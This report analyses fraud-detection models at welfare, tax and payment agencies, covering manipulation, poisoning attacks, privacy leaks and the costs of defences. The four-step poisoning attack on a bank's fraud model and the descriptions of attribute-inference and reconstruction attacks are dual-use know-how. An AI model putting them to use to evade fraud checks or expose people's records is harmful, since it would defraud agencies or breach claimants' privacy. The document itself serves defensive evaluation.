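| Rule | Error if nobody reacts | Error after people react |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
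| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Method that expects manipulation | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Same method with wrong estimates of cost | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The first retraining cut the weight of the easy-to-manipulate input from 3.04 to 0.06, but raised the weight of another from 0.06 to 2.09, and people manipulated that one instead. The researchers got these results by retraining on data from all earlier rounds. When they used only the latest round, the rule kept switching between a high and a low weight for the easy input.

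The researchers chose the numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail, so an error of 3,961 does not predict the error at any real agency. But the simulation gives retraining an unrealistic advantage, because the agency learns the correct outcome for every person after each round. A real agency would know the outcome only for the cases it investigated.

In the first column, which uses data from before people reacted, ordinary regression looks more than 30 times as accurate as the method that accounts for manipulation. An agency that tested models only on past cases would therefore choose ordinary regression, which fails once people react.

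### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can also deliberately exploit retraining. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated such an attack on banks' fraud detection systems. The study added artificial frauds to two real datasets of legitimate transactions, so it comes closer to a working system than most studies do, but it did not involve a live one.

The attacker controls the accounts of 30 victims and has seen how they normally spend money. The attack then repeats four steps:

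1. The attacker makes up transfers that resemble the victim's usual ones.
2. He tests them on his own imitation of the bank's model and submits those that pass.
3. The bank's model misses some of them, so the bank adds them to its training data as legitimate.
4. The bank retrains the model, which now accepts slightly more suspicious transfers, and the attacker raises the amounts.

The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, because the bank itself attaches the wrong label, just as an agency does when it counts an undetected false claim as honest.

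An attacker with full knowledge of the bank's system went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack 55 to 91 percent of the time, but often only after weeks. Average losses in these tests ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the system and the attacker's strategy. Filters for unusual records help little here because the attacker designs the transfers to look ordinary.

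Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning impractical in payment fraud because even a large group of fraudsters could hardly submit enough transactions to influence a model trained on the huge number a payment system handles. This is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could weaken the whole model, but Paladini and colleagues' attacker needs it to be wrong about only 30 customers. The bank also judges each transfer partly by the customer's own history, which the attacker is also changing.

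Small training sets are easier to poison than one as large as the IRS's. Only 52 of Rotterdam's training records described people under 27, so adding ten false "no fraud" results for young people would have made up about a sixth of the next model's training records for that age group.

Those ten people would each have had to deceive an investigator in person, though a corrupt investigator could have produced the same ten results with much less effort. At an agency that labels unaudited claims as honest, a fraud group wouldn't need to deceive or bribe anyone, because every false claim the model missed would enter the training data labeled as honest. The error could also last longer than at a bank, where a customer may notice missing money and complain, because a false claim in the claimant's own name has no such victim to report it.

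## Privacy defences and what they cost

An agency that finds a leak can often reduce it without changing the model's predictions, and it makes sense to try measures of that kind first. The table lists the main defences in rough order of cost.

| Defence | Helps most against | Leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inputs | Inference of a deleted attribute | Other fields that stand in for it | Some accuracy; harder fairness tests |
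| Access control and logging | Insiders who combine scores with files | People who need both; copies outside the agency | Staff time; less outside scrutiny |
| Query limits | Copying the model | Inference about a few chosen people | Fewer ways to check a correction |
| Bands instead of exact scores | Inference from an exact score | People near the edge of a band | Ties; less detail for an appeal |
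| Removing stored counts | Reconstruction of training records | Attacks that only run the model | Coarser scores; weaker audits |
| Simpler models | Reconstruction and membership inference | Inference from an exact score | Sometimes accuracy |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference | Inference about the person being scored | Accuracy, especially for small groups |

### Fewer inputs and fewer people with access

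If the agency deletes the addiction field and retrains the model, the contractor's analyst can no longer vary that field, and a leaked training file would reveal less. Other fields that correlate with addiction, such as missed appointments, may remain, so the tester should check whether the score still helps to predict addiction.

To measure how much removing the field weakens fraud detection, the agency can retrain the model without it and count how many real fraud cases still appear among the top 1,000. It needs randomly chosen investigations to do this, for the same reasons that applied to Rotterdam's training data. It also needs a separate, restricted copy of attributes such as gender to check whether the model treats men and women differently.

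Deleting harmless fields can make a model easier to attack. An outsider attacking a model like Rotterdam's has to know or guess 314 inputs, but if the city cut the list to 15, a neighbour might know most of them. The agency should therefore delete the sensitive fields and their proxies first.

Access control separates the things an attacker needs to combine. An analyst who prepares the records doesn't need the scores, and one who monitors the scores rarely needs the full records. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded in 2014 that strict access control may be the best answer where privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict. Access control fails once someone copies the files, because an analyst can then run the model at home. It also keeps out journalists and researchers, who found most of what the public knows about Rotterdam's model.

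An agency can detect an attack in progress from its logs if it knows what to look for. Attribute inference leaves a clear pattern of the same record submitted twice with one sensitive field changed. A test for discrimination leaves the same pattern, so whoever reads the logs needs a list of approved tests. The logs will also contain people's records and scores, so the agency should protect them and delete old entries.

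### Query limits and score bands

Query limits do little to stop an attacker who has a particular target. In the attacks that Kabir and colleagues studied, the attacker needs one query for each possible value of the hidden attribute. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an analyst could still test a yes-or-no attribute for 50 claimants each day. The same limit would seriously delay an attack that has to learn from many records. The label-only attack on the GSS needed 30,470 queries, which would take ten months at 100 a day.

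Restricting what users can submit for scoring works better than limiting how many queries they can run. If the system scores only the record on file and refuses edited versions, an analyst without the model file can't try out different values. But a caseworker then can't see whether correcting an address would change a claimant's score, so someone in the agency still needs permission to run that check.

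Bands replace an exact score with a range, such as "low", "medium" or "high". The fictional claimant scores 0.61 with an addiction record and 0.42 without one. Three equal bands put both scores in the middle band, so the analyst cannot tell from the band whether she has a record. Five equal bands have an edge at 0.6, which separates the two scores, so her band reveals her record just as the exact score did.

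If scores are spread evenly, the share of people whom bands fail to protect is roughly:

share exposed = d / w

Here d is how much the hidden attribute moves the score, and w is the band width, which must be larger than d. When d is 0.004, rounding to two decimals (w = 0.01) leaves about 40 percent of people exposed, while ten equal bands leave 4 percent exposed. When d is 0.19, even three equal bands leave 57 percent exposed, so the fictional claimant was lucky. An attribute with that much influence probably needs another defence.

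Bands also don't help against an attacker who already knows the real outcome. On the census data, the label-only attack, which uses no confidence scores, was right for 61.2 percent of people, compared with 62.6 percent for the confidence-score attack. Among the most exposed 5 percent, the label-only attack did slightly better.

The agency still needs exact scores to choose its top 1,000 cases. The ranking software can keep the scores and pass staff only a list of names. The list should be in random order, since a case's position would reveal much of what the bands hide. Bands also tell claimants less, because a person who corrects an error may stay in the same band and never learn that the correction changed their score.

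### Removing counts and simplifying the model

The attack that reconstructed training records from random forests relied on the number of training cases in each leaf. A forest can usually produce the same scores from the share of fraud cases in each leaf, so the agency can replace "2 of 3" with 0.667. A share can still hint at the original counts. In a small dataset, 0.615 points to 8 fraud cases out of 13, so the agency should round the shares before releasing the file.

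To protect privacy, an agency can store only the most common class in each leaf of a random forest, without the counts. Each tree then casts a single vote, so a forest of ten trees can give only 11 different scores. In a city with 30,000 recipients, thousands of people would tie. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025), by Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, warns that such forests may predict less well and that auditors often need the counts. The paper's attack would need changes to work on a forest without counts.

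Hiding the size of the training set offers little protection. When Gorgé and colleagues ran their attack without this information, it took longer and made slightly more errors, but usually still worked.

A simpler model has less room to store individual records. The same paper includes some forests with almost no added noise, which show the effect of simplicity alone. The error is the share of yes-or-no attributes that the attacker gets wrong, and random guessing on the COMPAS records gives 0.21. Against a single tree with three levels of questions, the attacker's error was 0.25, which is no better than guessing. The error fell to 0.16 for a single tree with seven levels and to 0.06 for five trees with five levels each, by which point most of the protection was lost.

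Using a simple model doesn't protect privacy when the attacker knows someone's score or outcome. The warfarin model, a linear regression, predicted doses at least as well as many more complex methods, but attackers could still use it to infer patients' gene variants. A simple model can even make the attack easier, because it has fewer unknown inputs to infer.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the release of a model can depend on any one person's record. It does this by adding random noise during training or to the finished model. The definition compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ by one record:

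P(K(D₁) ∈ U) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) ∈ U)

K is the procedure, including the added noise, that turns the data into the released model, and U is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every U. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more noise and more protection.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker believes there is a 10 percent chance that a claimant is in the training data. The released model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, which gives these upper limits:

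| Budget (ε) | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability after seeing the model | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 11% | At most 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 23% | At most 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% | At most 14.8% |

A privacy budget of 5 can let an attacker become almost certain whether the city investigated someone. This is the worst case, and a real attack may be much less accurate than the limit allows.

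Privacy budgets also add up across releases. If an agency publishes a new model every year with a budget of 1, after five years it will have used a budget of 5 for anyone whose record was used in all five models. Further calculations from a released model use no additional budget.

#### The budget for a forest

The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to protect a count. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

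published count = true count + Y, where Y has density (1 / 2b) × e^(−|y| / b)

The scale b, which is also the average size of the noise, equals the largest change one person can make to the count, divided by the budget ε. One person changes a count by at most 1, so b = 1 / ε. Adding someone to the dataset therefore changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

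Gorgé and colleagues attacked forests that use this mechanism. The training software picks each tree's questions at random, without looking at the data, so choosing them uses none of the privacy budget. It then sends every training record through every tree, counts the cases of each class in each leaf, and adds noise to the counts.

With a budget of 5 and 10 trees, the calculation goes like this:

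1. Each person is in all 10 trees, so the trees have to share the budget: 5 / 10 = 0.5 for each tree.
2. Within a tree, each person is in one leaf and one class, so they affect only one count. Every count can therefore use the tree's full 0.5.
3. The noise on each count has a scale of 1 / 0.5 = 2.
4. A tree with five levels of questions has 32 leaves. With 100 records, the average leaf holds about three people.

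The noise added to a leaf of a decision tree can easily be larger than the number of people in that leaf. Suppose a leaf holds two people who reoffended and one who didn't. If the noise adds 3 to the first count and takes 1 from the second, the published counts are five and zero.

#### What the attacker recovered

The attack still works because the same people appear in all 10 trees, and each tree's counts have fresh noise. A constraint solver searches for the set of records that would most probably have produced the published counts. Larger noise is less likely under the Laplace distribution, so this is roughly the set that requires the least total noise to match those counts.

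The table shows the error for forests of 10 trees with five levels of questions, averaged over five runs. Each forest was trained on 100 records.

| Budget | Noise scale | COMPAS | Adult | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

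At a privacy budget of 5, the attacker got about one of the 15 COMPAS attributes wrong per person, compared with about three for random guessing. At a budget of 0.1, guessing without the forest would have been more accurate than the attack, because the solver was mostly fitting noise.

According to the paper's abstract, the only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a constant model, which gives everyone the most common answer. The detailed results include a few exceptions, with 1, 20 or 30 trees. A single tree contains little information, and splitting the privacy budget across 30 trees makes each count very noisy. Some of the large forests' protection may also come from the solver's two-hour limit, in which case an attacker with more time could get past it.

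#### Why the guarantee still holds

Differential privacy limits what a person's own record adds to the release, but not what other people's records reveal about that person. If most people in the data with a long criminal history are men over 25, an attacker can fill in a plausible record for someone with a long history and get most of it right. The attacker would have done just as well if that person had never been in the data. Gorgé and colleagues say that differential privacy gives no direct theoretical protection against reconstructing a dataset.

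The guarantee itself is also weak at a privacy budget of 5, because it allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 148. The 0.07 error could therefore include a good deal of information about individuals without violating the guarantee.

The published figures don't show which of the two explanations is right. An imputation baseline would probably have an error below 0.21, and the attack's error of 0.16 at a budget of 1 might be no better than the baseline's. A tester can find out by also matching the reconstructed records against 100 new people from the same population. If the attack has recovered only general patterns, the new people should match equally well.

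The apparent trade-off between privacy and accuracy depends heavily on the sample size of 100. Gorgé and colleagues chose this size partly to keep computing time manageable, and they report that larger samples didn't improve the forests' predictions. But the amount of noise depends on the privacy budget and the number of trees, not on the number of records. With Rotterdam's 12,700 records, the same 32 leaves would hold about 400 people each, so noise of scale 2 would barely affect the predictions, and the membership guarantee would be the same.

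A large agency may therefore get useful predictions at a privacy budget that made the small forests' predictions useless. It is unknown whether the reconstruction would also fail on a dataset that large. The counts would have smaller relative errors, but the solver would have to work out 12,700 records instead of 100.

More data also makes it possible to train each tree on a separate group of people. Each tree can then use the whole privacy budget, and the attacker can't compare trees to cancel out the noise. Splitting 100 records this way leaves 10 people per tree, which is too few to be useful. With 12,700 records, each tree gets 1,270, though that is still far less data than each tree had before.

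### The harm done by noisy predictions

In their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues tried to measure harm to patients directly, because a fall in accuracy doesn't show who gets hurt. They simulated patients whose first dose came from a private model. Each patient took the drug for 90 days, with the usual adjustments after blood tests, and the researchers calculated the risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

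No privacy budget in the study gave both safe doses and privacy. With a budget of 1 or less, the model no longer exposed the patients in its training data more than anyone else. But at budgets of 5 or less, the simulated risk of death rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary care, in which everyone starts on the same dose. At budgets above 5, the doses were useful, but the model leaked gene variants, and at 20 it leaked almost as much as a model without noise.

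These results are old and come from two early methods, but the comparison is still a good one for an agency to copy. A fixed dose needs no model and leaks nothing, and the same is true when a welfare office picks people to investigate at random. If a private model finds little more fraud than random selection, the agency may be better off without the model.

Fredrikson and colleagues also found that the privacy budget, epsilon, doesn't by itself determine how much information leaks. They compared private regression models with private histograms, which are noisy summaries of the whole dataset. At the same budget, the histograms revealed more about patients' genes. A supplier who quotes only epsilon therefore hasn't given enough information to judge how much a system leaks.

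#### Small groups get the worst of it

The noise on a count doesn't shrink when the group does. Take a forest of 100 trees trained on Rotterdam's data with a budget of 5. Each tree gets 0.05, so the noise has a scale of 20. Suppose half the people in every leaf have the fraud label, and the noise happens to add 20 to the fraud cases and remove 20 from the others:

| People in the leaf | True fraud rate | Published fraud rate |
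|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 55% |
| 52 | 50% | 88% |

The smaller leaf has 52 people because Rotterdam's training data included 52 people under 27. Averaging over many trees cancels some of the noise, but young people's scores would still be much less reliable than everyone else's. Gorgé and colleagues make the same point about small leaves in general.

Experiments provide weaker evidence than the arithmetic that privacy protection harms smaller groups more. The closest example, the medical study *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, tested a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. With a privacy budget of 8, estimated deaths rose by 0.6 percent among the mildest cases and 4.6 percent among moderate ones, but fell by 4 percent among the most severe. Because the groups differed in how ill the patients were, these unequal effects don't show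 that smaller groups are harmed more.

An agency can measure how much the privacy noise affects who is selected by training the private model many times with different noise. For each group, it then counts how often members move in or out of the top 1,000. People whose selection depends on the noise have a fair complaint, because nothing in their file explains why the agency chose them.

### Fairness interventions and privacy

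An agency that finds such a gap may retrain its model to treat groups more equally. This can change how much private information the model leaks, but findings are mixed on whether it leaks more or less.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, tested five ways of making a classifier fairer on three collections of face photographs. In a typical test, the model predicted whether a person was smiling, and the sensitive attribute was gender. They built training data in which the majority group outnumbered the minority nine to one. Existing membership and attribute attacks did worse on the fairer models. Tian and colleagues say this is because fairness training removes information about the sensitive attribute and makes the model less confident about most of its training data.

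An attacker who has both the original model and the fairer version can compare their predictions for the same person. The size of the change differs between people inside and outside the training data, and also between groups, so the comparison made both kinds of attack on the fairer model stronger.

An open agency would naturally prove that its model has become fairer by publishing the versions from before and after the change, but this gives the attacker what they need. The agency could instead publish fairness results for both versions and release only the new model, though earlier copies may already be in circulation.

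By contrast, an earlier study by Chang and Shokri, which Tian and colleagues describe, found that making a model fairer made membership attacks more successful. The study mainly used decision trees and tabular data, a setting much closer to a welfare or tax model than photographs are. An agency should therefore assume that a fairness intervention may increase the leak, and repeat its membership tests afterwards.

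Making predictions fairer also doesn't equalise privacy risk between groups. Kabir and colleagues arranged census data to make one sex easier to attack, and the attack's success differed by 12.5 percentage points between men and women. A standard fairness constraint reduced the gap only to 11.5 points. Another defence, which penalises the model during training for linking the sensitive attribute to the outcome, closed the gap only when the penalty was strong enough to make the predictions worse. This was true even when they applied the penalty only to the more exposed group.

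Their own defence changes the training data. It finds the group in which the sensitive attribute and the outcome are least correlated, then drops records from the other groups until the correlation there is equally low. This reduced the gap to 2.1 points and kept the model about as accurate as before, even though it removed a third of the training data. With 51 groups instead of two, the gap fell from 22.9 to 10.9 points.

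The method suits an agency with plenty of data better than one like Rotterdam, which has only 52 records of young people and so can't drop many of them. The results also come from neural networks, and the method doesn't protect against an analyst who has the exact score and every other input.

### Protecting the person being scored

Differential privacy doesn't stop the analyst's attack either, since the claimant she targets need not be in the training data. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a guarantee for that person. The model has to give the same result for every record close to hers:

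f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance R of x

The guarantee holds with at least 1 − α confidence. An attacker who sees only the result can then tell a person's record from a nearby one with probability at most ½ + α/2. In the paper's tests, α is 0.01, so the attacker is right at most 50.5 percent of the time.

To achieve this, the software makes many copies of the person's record, adds random noise to the inputs of each, and runs the model on all of them. It reports the class that most copies receive. With two classes, the protected distance is roughly:

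R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the amount of noise, p is the share of copies that agree, with an allowance for sampling error, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If 90 percent of the copies agree, R is 1.28σ. If only 60 percent agree, it is 0.25σ. People near the cut-off therefore get the least protection, and they are also the people for whom one attribute is most likely to decide the flag.

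The paper tests the method on a medical insurance dataset of 100,000 records, using boosted trees to predict which people need high-risk care. The attacker knows everything about a person except their age and sees that the model labelled them high-risk.

| Noise (σ) | Typical range of possible ages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 years | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

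The defence lowered accuracy by almost 16 percentage points and widened the attacker's uncertainty about the patient's age by about six and a half years. That is a small privacy gain for such a large loss of accuracy, although the true gain may be larger because the attacker only searched ages from 0 to 60. The starting accuracy of 100 percent is also far higher than a fraud model could realistically achieve.

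The method did much better against an attack designed to rebuild recognisable faces from a facial-recognition model. It reduced the attack's success rate from 73 to 21 percent while the model stayed 98.4 percent accurate, and adding more noise reduced the rate to 4 percent. Training with differential privacy reduced it to 17 percent, but only when accuracy fell to 61.7 percent. However, those models had privacy budgets in the millions, which make the formal guarantee meaningless, so the comparison is weak evidence of how differential privacy performs at a sensible budget.

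The strongest setting in the insurance test runs the model 5,000 times per person. That would slow down an online service, but a city that scores 30,000 recipients once a year could probably manage the 150 million runs. The harder problem is that the guarantee covers only the class, so the analyst's attack still works if a caseworker can also see an exact score.

The guarantee hides a yes-or-no field, such as an addiction record, only if R is larger than the gap between "yes" and "no" on the model's scale, and a tester would have to check this for each person. The method also doesn't stop someone from copying the model through many queries, because copying requires only the model's general behaviour, not the fine detail around any one record.

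## Defences against manipulation and what they cost

An agency can make a score harder to manipulate by checking what people report, by ignoring inputs they can easily falsify, or by training the model on the assumption that some records will be falsified. Each of these defences has drawbacks, often for people who haven't manipulated anything. Random audits have drawbacks too, but without them an agency can't tell whether its other defences work.

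### Checking reports against other records

When an employer reports wages directly to the tax authority, the taxpayer can no longer lower that figure. The FraudBench results from Zeng and colleagues suggest how much protection a model can get from fields that the person being scored cannot change. On online payments, their undefended neural network scored 0.433 out of a perfect 1 for ranking fraud in unaltered records. The score fell to 0.079 when the attacker could change any field, but only to 0.412 when the attacker could change just the fields a customer controls.

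On the Lending Club loans, the same restriction made no difference because borrowers control so many of the important fields. An agency should therefore find out which inputs most affect its scores before it pays for outside data to check those inputs.

Checking one field can also shift manipulation to another, as it did from revenue to costs in Ecuador. Checking revenue does little unless the agency can also verify the costs that offset reported revenue.

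Outside records usually make a model more accurate on ordinary cases, but they contain mistakes. Suppose a city has 30,000 recipients and can investigate only about 1,000 of them. If it uses a register that is wrong about 1 percent of recipients, 300 people will be falsely flagged as mismatches, and they may have to prove that a record kept by someone else is wrong. Checks against outside records also cover employees better than self-employed people, whose figures often have no outside record.

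### Dropping inputs that people can easily change

An agency can remove every input that the person being scored controls, which stops any attack that works through those inputs. To measure the resulting loss of accuracy, Kireev and colleagues set all such inputs to zero in both training and testing. The table shows the share of cases that their models classified correctly.

| Data | Inputs the attacker can change | All inputs | Changeable inputs removed | Random guessing |
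|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | Account age, likes, retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Online payments | Card type, email domain, device | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 28 of 33 inputs | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Removing the changeable inputs barely reduced accuracy on the Twitter data, so there was no reason to try a more complicated defence. On the home loan data, it eliminated more than two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Kireev and colleagues treat the model's accuracy without these inputs as the minimum for other defences. If a defended model is less accurate than that, the agency would do better to remove the inputs.

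These defences can also disadvantage honest people. If the model ignores rent because some claimants could lie about it, it can't account for a claimant whose savings are low because her rent is high. Correcting a false deduction also doesn't improve a person's score.

### Consistency rules and clipping

Rejecting records whose fields contradict each other takes few resources and catches careless manipulation. It does little against someone who knows the rules, as the FraudBench attacks on the Lending Club loans showed.

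People with unusual but genuine circumstances are the most likely to suffer. If the software assumes that all children in a household live there full-time, a parent with shared custody may be unable to file a correct claim. The agency can reduce this harm by having a person review rejected records, but this takes staff time.

Clipping replaces extreme values with a limit, which the FraudBench software sets at three standard deviations from the average. On tax returns, this might mean the model receives the same value for a deduction of €200,000 as for one of €60,000.

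Clipping was a poor match for the attack, which moved each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so most altered values would have stayed well inside the limits. Clipping also removed extreme values that may have helped the model recognise fraud.

### The defences FraudBench compared

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled altered cases to the training data so the model learns to classify them correctly. Zeng and colleagues compared it with clipping and an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. The other defences protected a neural network on its own. The table gives the scores for ranking bad cases. All columns except the first show scores under attack, where the attacker could change only the fields a real attacker would control.

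| Dataset | Untouched, no defence | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The last row is an exception, because those fields have no names and the attacker could change all of them. Its figures also varied so much between runs that most of the differences mean little.

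Adversarial training was the strongest defence for the neural network on the other three datasets, while clipping never improved on having no defence. Adversarial training made the largest difference on Lending Club, where a random ordering would score about 0.20 because a fifth of the loans are bad. Under attack, the undefended network did much worse than random, while the adversarially trained one did better.

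The ensemble did badly on all three datasets with rules. On the online payments dataset, its score of 0.030 was no better than a random ordering. Averaging several models can help if an attacker has to fool all of them, but here the weakest model seems to have determined the result. In a separate test on Lending Club, Square Attack changed almost ten times as many predictions by the ensemble as by the boosted trees alone. An agency that adds a neural network to its boosted trees could therefore make its system easier to manipulate.

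Two adversarial training results look almost too good. On the Lending Club and online payments data, the defended network scored higher under attack than the undefended one did on untouched records. Training on altered records may have improved the model in general, or the attack, which took only ten steps, may have missed changes that would have worked.

On the anonymised card payments, the boosted trees scored 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Because results can vary this much between attacks, a supplier's claim that a model is robust means little without a list of the attacks it withstood.

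Zeng and colleagues don't report how the adversarially trained networks performed on records that hadn't been manipulated, so FraudBench can't show how much the defence worsens performance on them. Two other studies give figures for this.

### Training against an attacker with a budget

Standard adversarial training limits the size of the changes that an attacker can make. Kireev and colleagues limit their cost instead. The training software looks for the model that minimises the average of:

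the largest error on any x′ with cost(x, x′) ≤ B

Here x is the original record, x′ is an altered version, and B is the attacker's budget. For each record, the software searches for the change within that budget that most increases the current model's error. It then adjusts the model to score the altered record correctly, and repeats both steps many times.

A single budget doesn't suit everyone. The fictional taxpayer had €4,500 at stake and could escape an audit by paying €1,500 more in tax. Training a model with a budget of €1,000, to resist changes costing up to that amount, would not have covered his case. For someone with only €300 at stake, the same training would guard against changes too expensive to be worth making.

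Kireev and colleagues therefore also tried a separate budget for each record:

B(x) = gain(x) − smallest profit worth the trouble

This defence puts the most protection where an attacker has the most to gain. On the home loan data, it reduced the attack's success rate by 40 percent without affecting accuracy, even when training assumed that attackers would act only for a profit of $1 million. Using a single budget helped much less on that data, and one setting let some attackers profit more than they could against an undefended model.

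The defence works poorly if training assumes too small or too large a budget for the attacker. When training on the online payments assumed a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker still made a high profit. Assuming a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that dropping the three changeable inputs would have been better. The method also needs gradients, so it can't directly train a model made of decision trees.

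#### Carrying a change through to computed inputs

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of adversarial training for boosted trees. It also addresses a problem shared by tax and benefit models, where people fill in raw fields but the model often uses inputs calculated from them.

When the fictional taxpayer raises his reported income to match his employer's figure, the mismatch disappears and his deductions fall from 40 to 38.5 percent of his reported income. If the training software only switched the mismatch flag from 1 to 0, it would miss the change in the deduction percentage and could produce combinations that no real return would have.

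Melo and colleagues change the raw fields and recalculate everything that depends on them. If payments on a card total 1,200 in the past hour and a fraudster reduces the latest one from 100 to 50, the hourly total becomes 1,150. Changing the time of a payment is harder, because it affects which other payments belong in the total. Recalculating those totals exactly would be slow, so they trained additional models to estimate them and dropped the inputs that the models estimated poorly.

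Fraud experts also rated how difficult each change would be. Disguising a location scored 4 points, for example, and switching to a completely different card scored 49. The software searched for the most effective changes within a points limit, added them to the training data and updated the decision trees.

A test of adversarial training used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2 percent were fraudulent. Under moderate attack, the training prevented a drop in performance of about 30 percent. Under the strongest attacks, an undefended model did no better than guessing. On ordinary payments, the defended models performed 4 to 7 percent worse, and those trained against the strongest attacks lost the most. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. The data is private, so outsiders can't use it to check the results.

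Suppose a welfare office carries out 1,000 investigations a year and uncovers 300 cases of fraud. If a defence makes its model find 5 percent fewer, the office will miss 15 of those cases and investigate 15 more honest people instead. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how much manipulation it prevents, which the office can't learn from a test on old data.

### Choosing inputs as a two-player game

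Tan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (2026), use a different approach. Their system, GAMER, sometimes ignores an input at random, so a fraudster may pay to falsify something that turns out not to count. The probability of using an input is:

p = min(1, C / G)

C is the cost of falsifying the input, and G is what the fraudster gains from doing so when the model uses it. If C is greater than G, the model always uses the input. Otherwise, the formula sets p so that the fraudster does equally well whether or not he falsifies it.

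In the paper's example, a successful fraud is worth $50 and falsifying an input costs $4. If the model uses the input, falsifying it raises the chance of escaping detection from 20.71 to 37.59 percent, so:

G = 50 × (0.3759 − 0.2071) = $8.44

p = 4 / 8.44 = 0.47

The paper prints 0.45, which doesn't fit its formula. With p at 0.47, the fraudster makes about $11.48 per attempt, compared with $14.80 against an undefended model and $14.41 after adversarial training.

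Ignoring inputs loses information, so GAMER runs one model on every input and another on the random selection. If their predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the system treats the record as possibly falsified and uses the second model's prediction. It still keeps any fraud warning from the first model, because a fraudster is unlikely to falsify a record to make it look worse.

On the IEEE-CIS online payments data, the system reduced performance in ordinary cases much less than adversarial training did. The table shows F1 scores. AutoAttack is a set of standard attacks on neural networks.

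| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 0.52–0.61 | 0.03–0.47 | 0.04–0.48 |
| GAMER | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Tan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the F1 score on ordinary payments by 27 to 37 percent, far more than the 4 to 7 percent loss that Melo and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures and data, but the choice of altered cases for training probably explains much of the gap. Tan and colleagues altered cases with methods from image research, while Melo and colleagues used changes that fraudsters actually make. Poorly chosen cases make a model ignore useful information without preparing it for real manipulation.

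Tan and colleagues, some of whom work at Ant Group, also tested GAMER on a real attack, using data from a large online payment company that suffered a wave of falsified transactions in January 2023. Models trained on data from the previous autumn had F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.55 over the two test months, and GAMER raised them to between 0.67 and 0.68, an improvement of about 25 percent. The paper's headline figure of 67.5 percent seems to be an average of daily improvements, which gives more weight to days when the old model failed badly. The tests included a boosted-tree model, so this evidence is more relevant than most to a system like Rotterdam's.

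According to the paper, deploying the system raised fraudsters' costs by about 20 percent and reduced daily attack attempts by 10 to 20 percent, but the attackers moved to other payment platforms. A benefit office's losses could similarly move to another office.

GAMER was less sensitive to wrong cost estimates than Kireev and colleagues' training method. Errors of up to 300 percent reduced its average F1 score by only 6.5 percent. But it assumes that fraudsters falsify each input independently, which is often untrue of a tax return.

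Two claimants with identical records could get different decisions because the software randomly ignored different inputs. A government agency would have to record each random selection so that a reviewer could reproduce the score, and it would still find it hard to tell a claimant that chance decided which facts counted.

### Retraining and random audits

Retraining lets a model learn from new kinds of manipulation, and the falling scores at the payment company show why an old model can't stay in place. But in the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the first retraining mostly shifted people's manipulation from one input to another. Retraining can also change the scores of people whose circumstances haven't changed. Most importantly, it needs correct labels, and an agency that chooses whom to investigate by score gets no labels for people who successfully lowered their scores.

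Random audits supply those labels. Suppose a city like Rotterdam has 30,000 recipients and can carry out 1,000 investigations a year. It chooses 900 by score and 100 at random from the other 29,100 people. Each of those people then has this chance of an investigation:

100 / 29,100 = 0.34 percent a year

The random audits deter very little cheating. If a claimant would lose €4,500 when caught, the audits add only about €15 to the expected cost of cheating. Their one advantage as a deterrent is that claimants cannot lower their chance of being selected by changing what they put on a form.

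The labels are more useful, but 100 random cases give only a rough estimate. If 21 of the 100 people are labelled "yes fraud", the true share could plausibly be between 14 and 30 percent, or roughly 4,100 to 8,700 people. Each case represents 291 people, so one more fraud case raises the estimate by 291.

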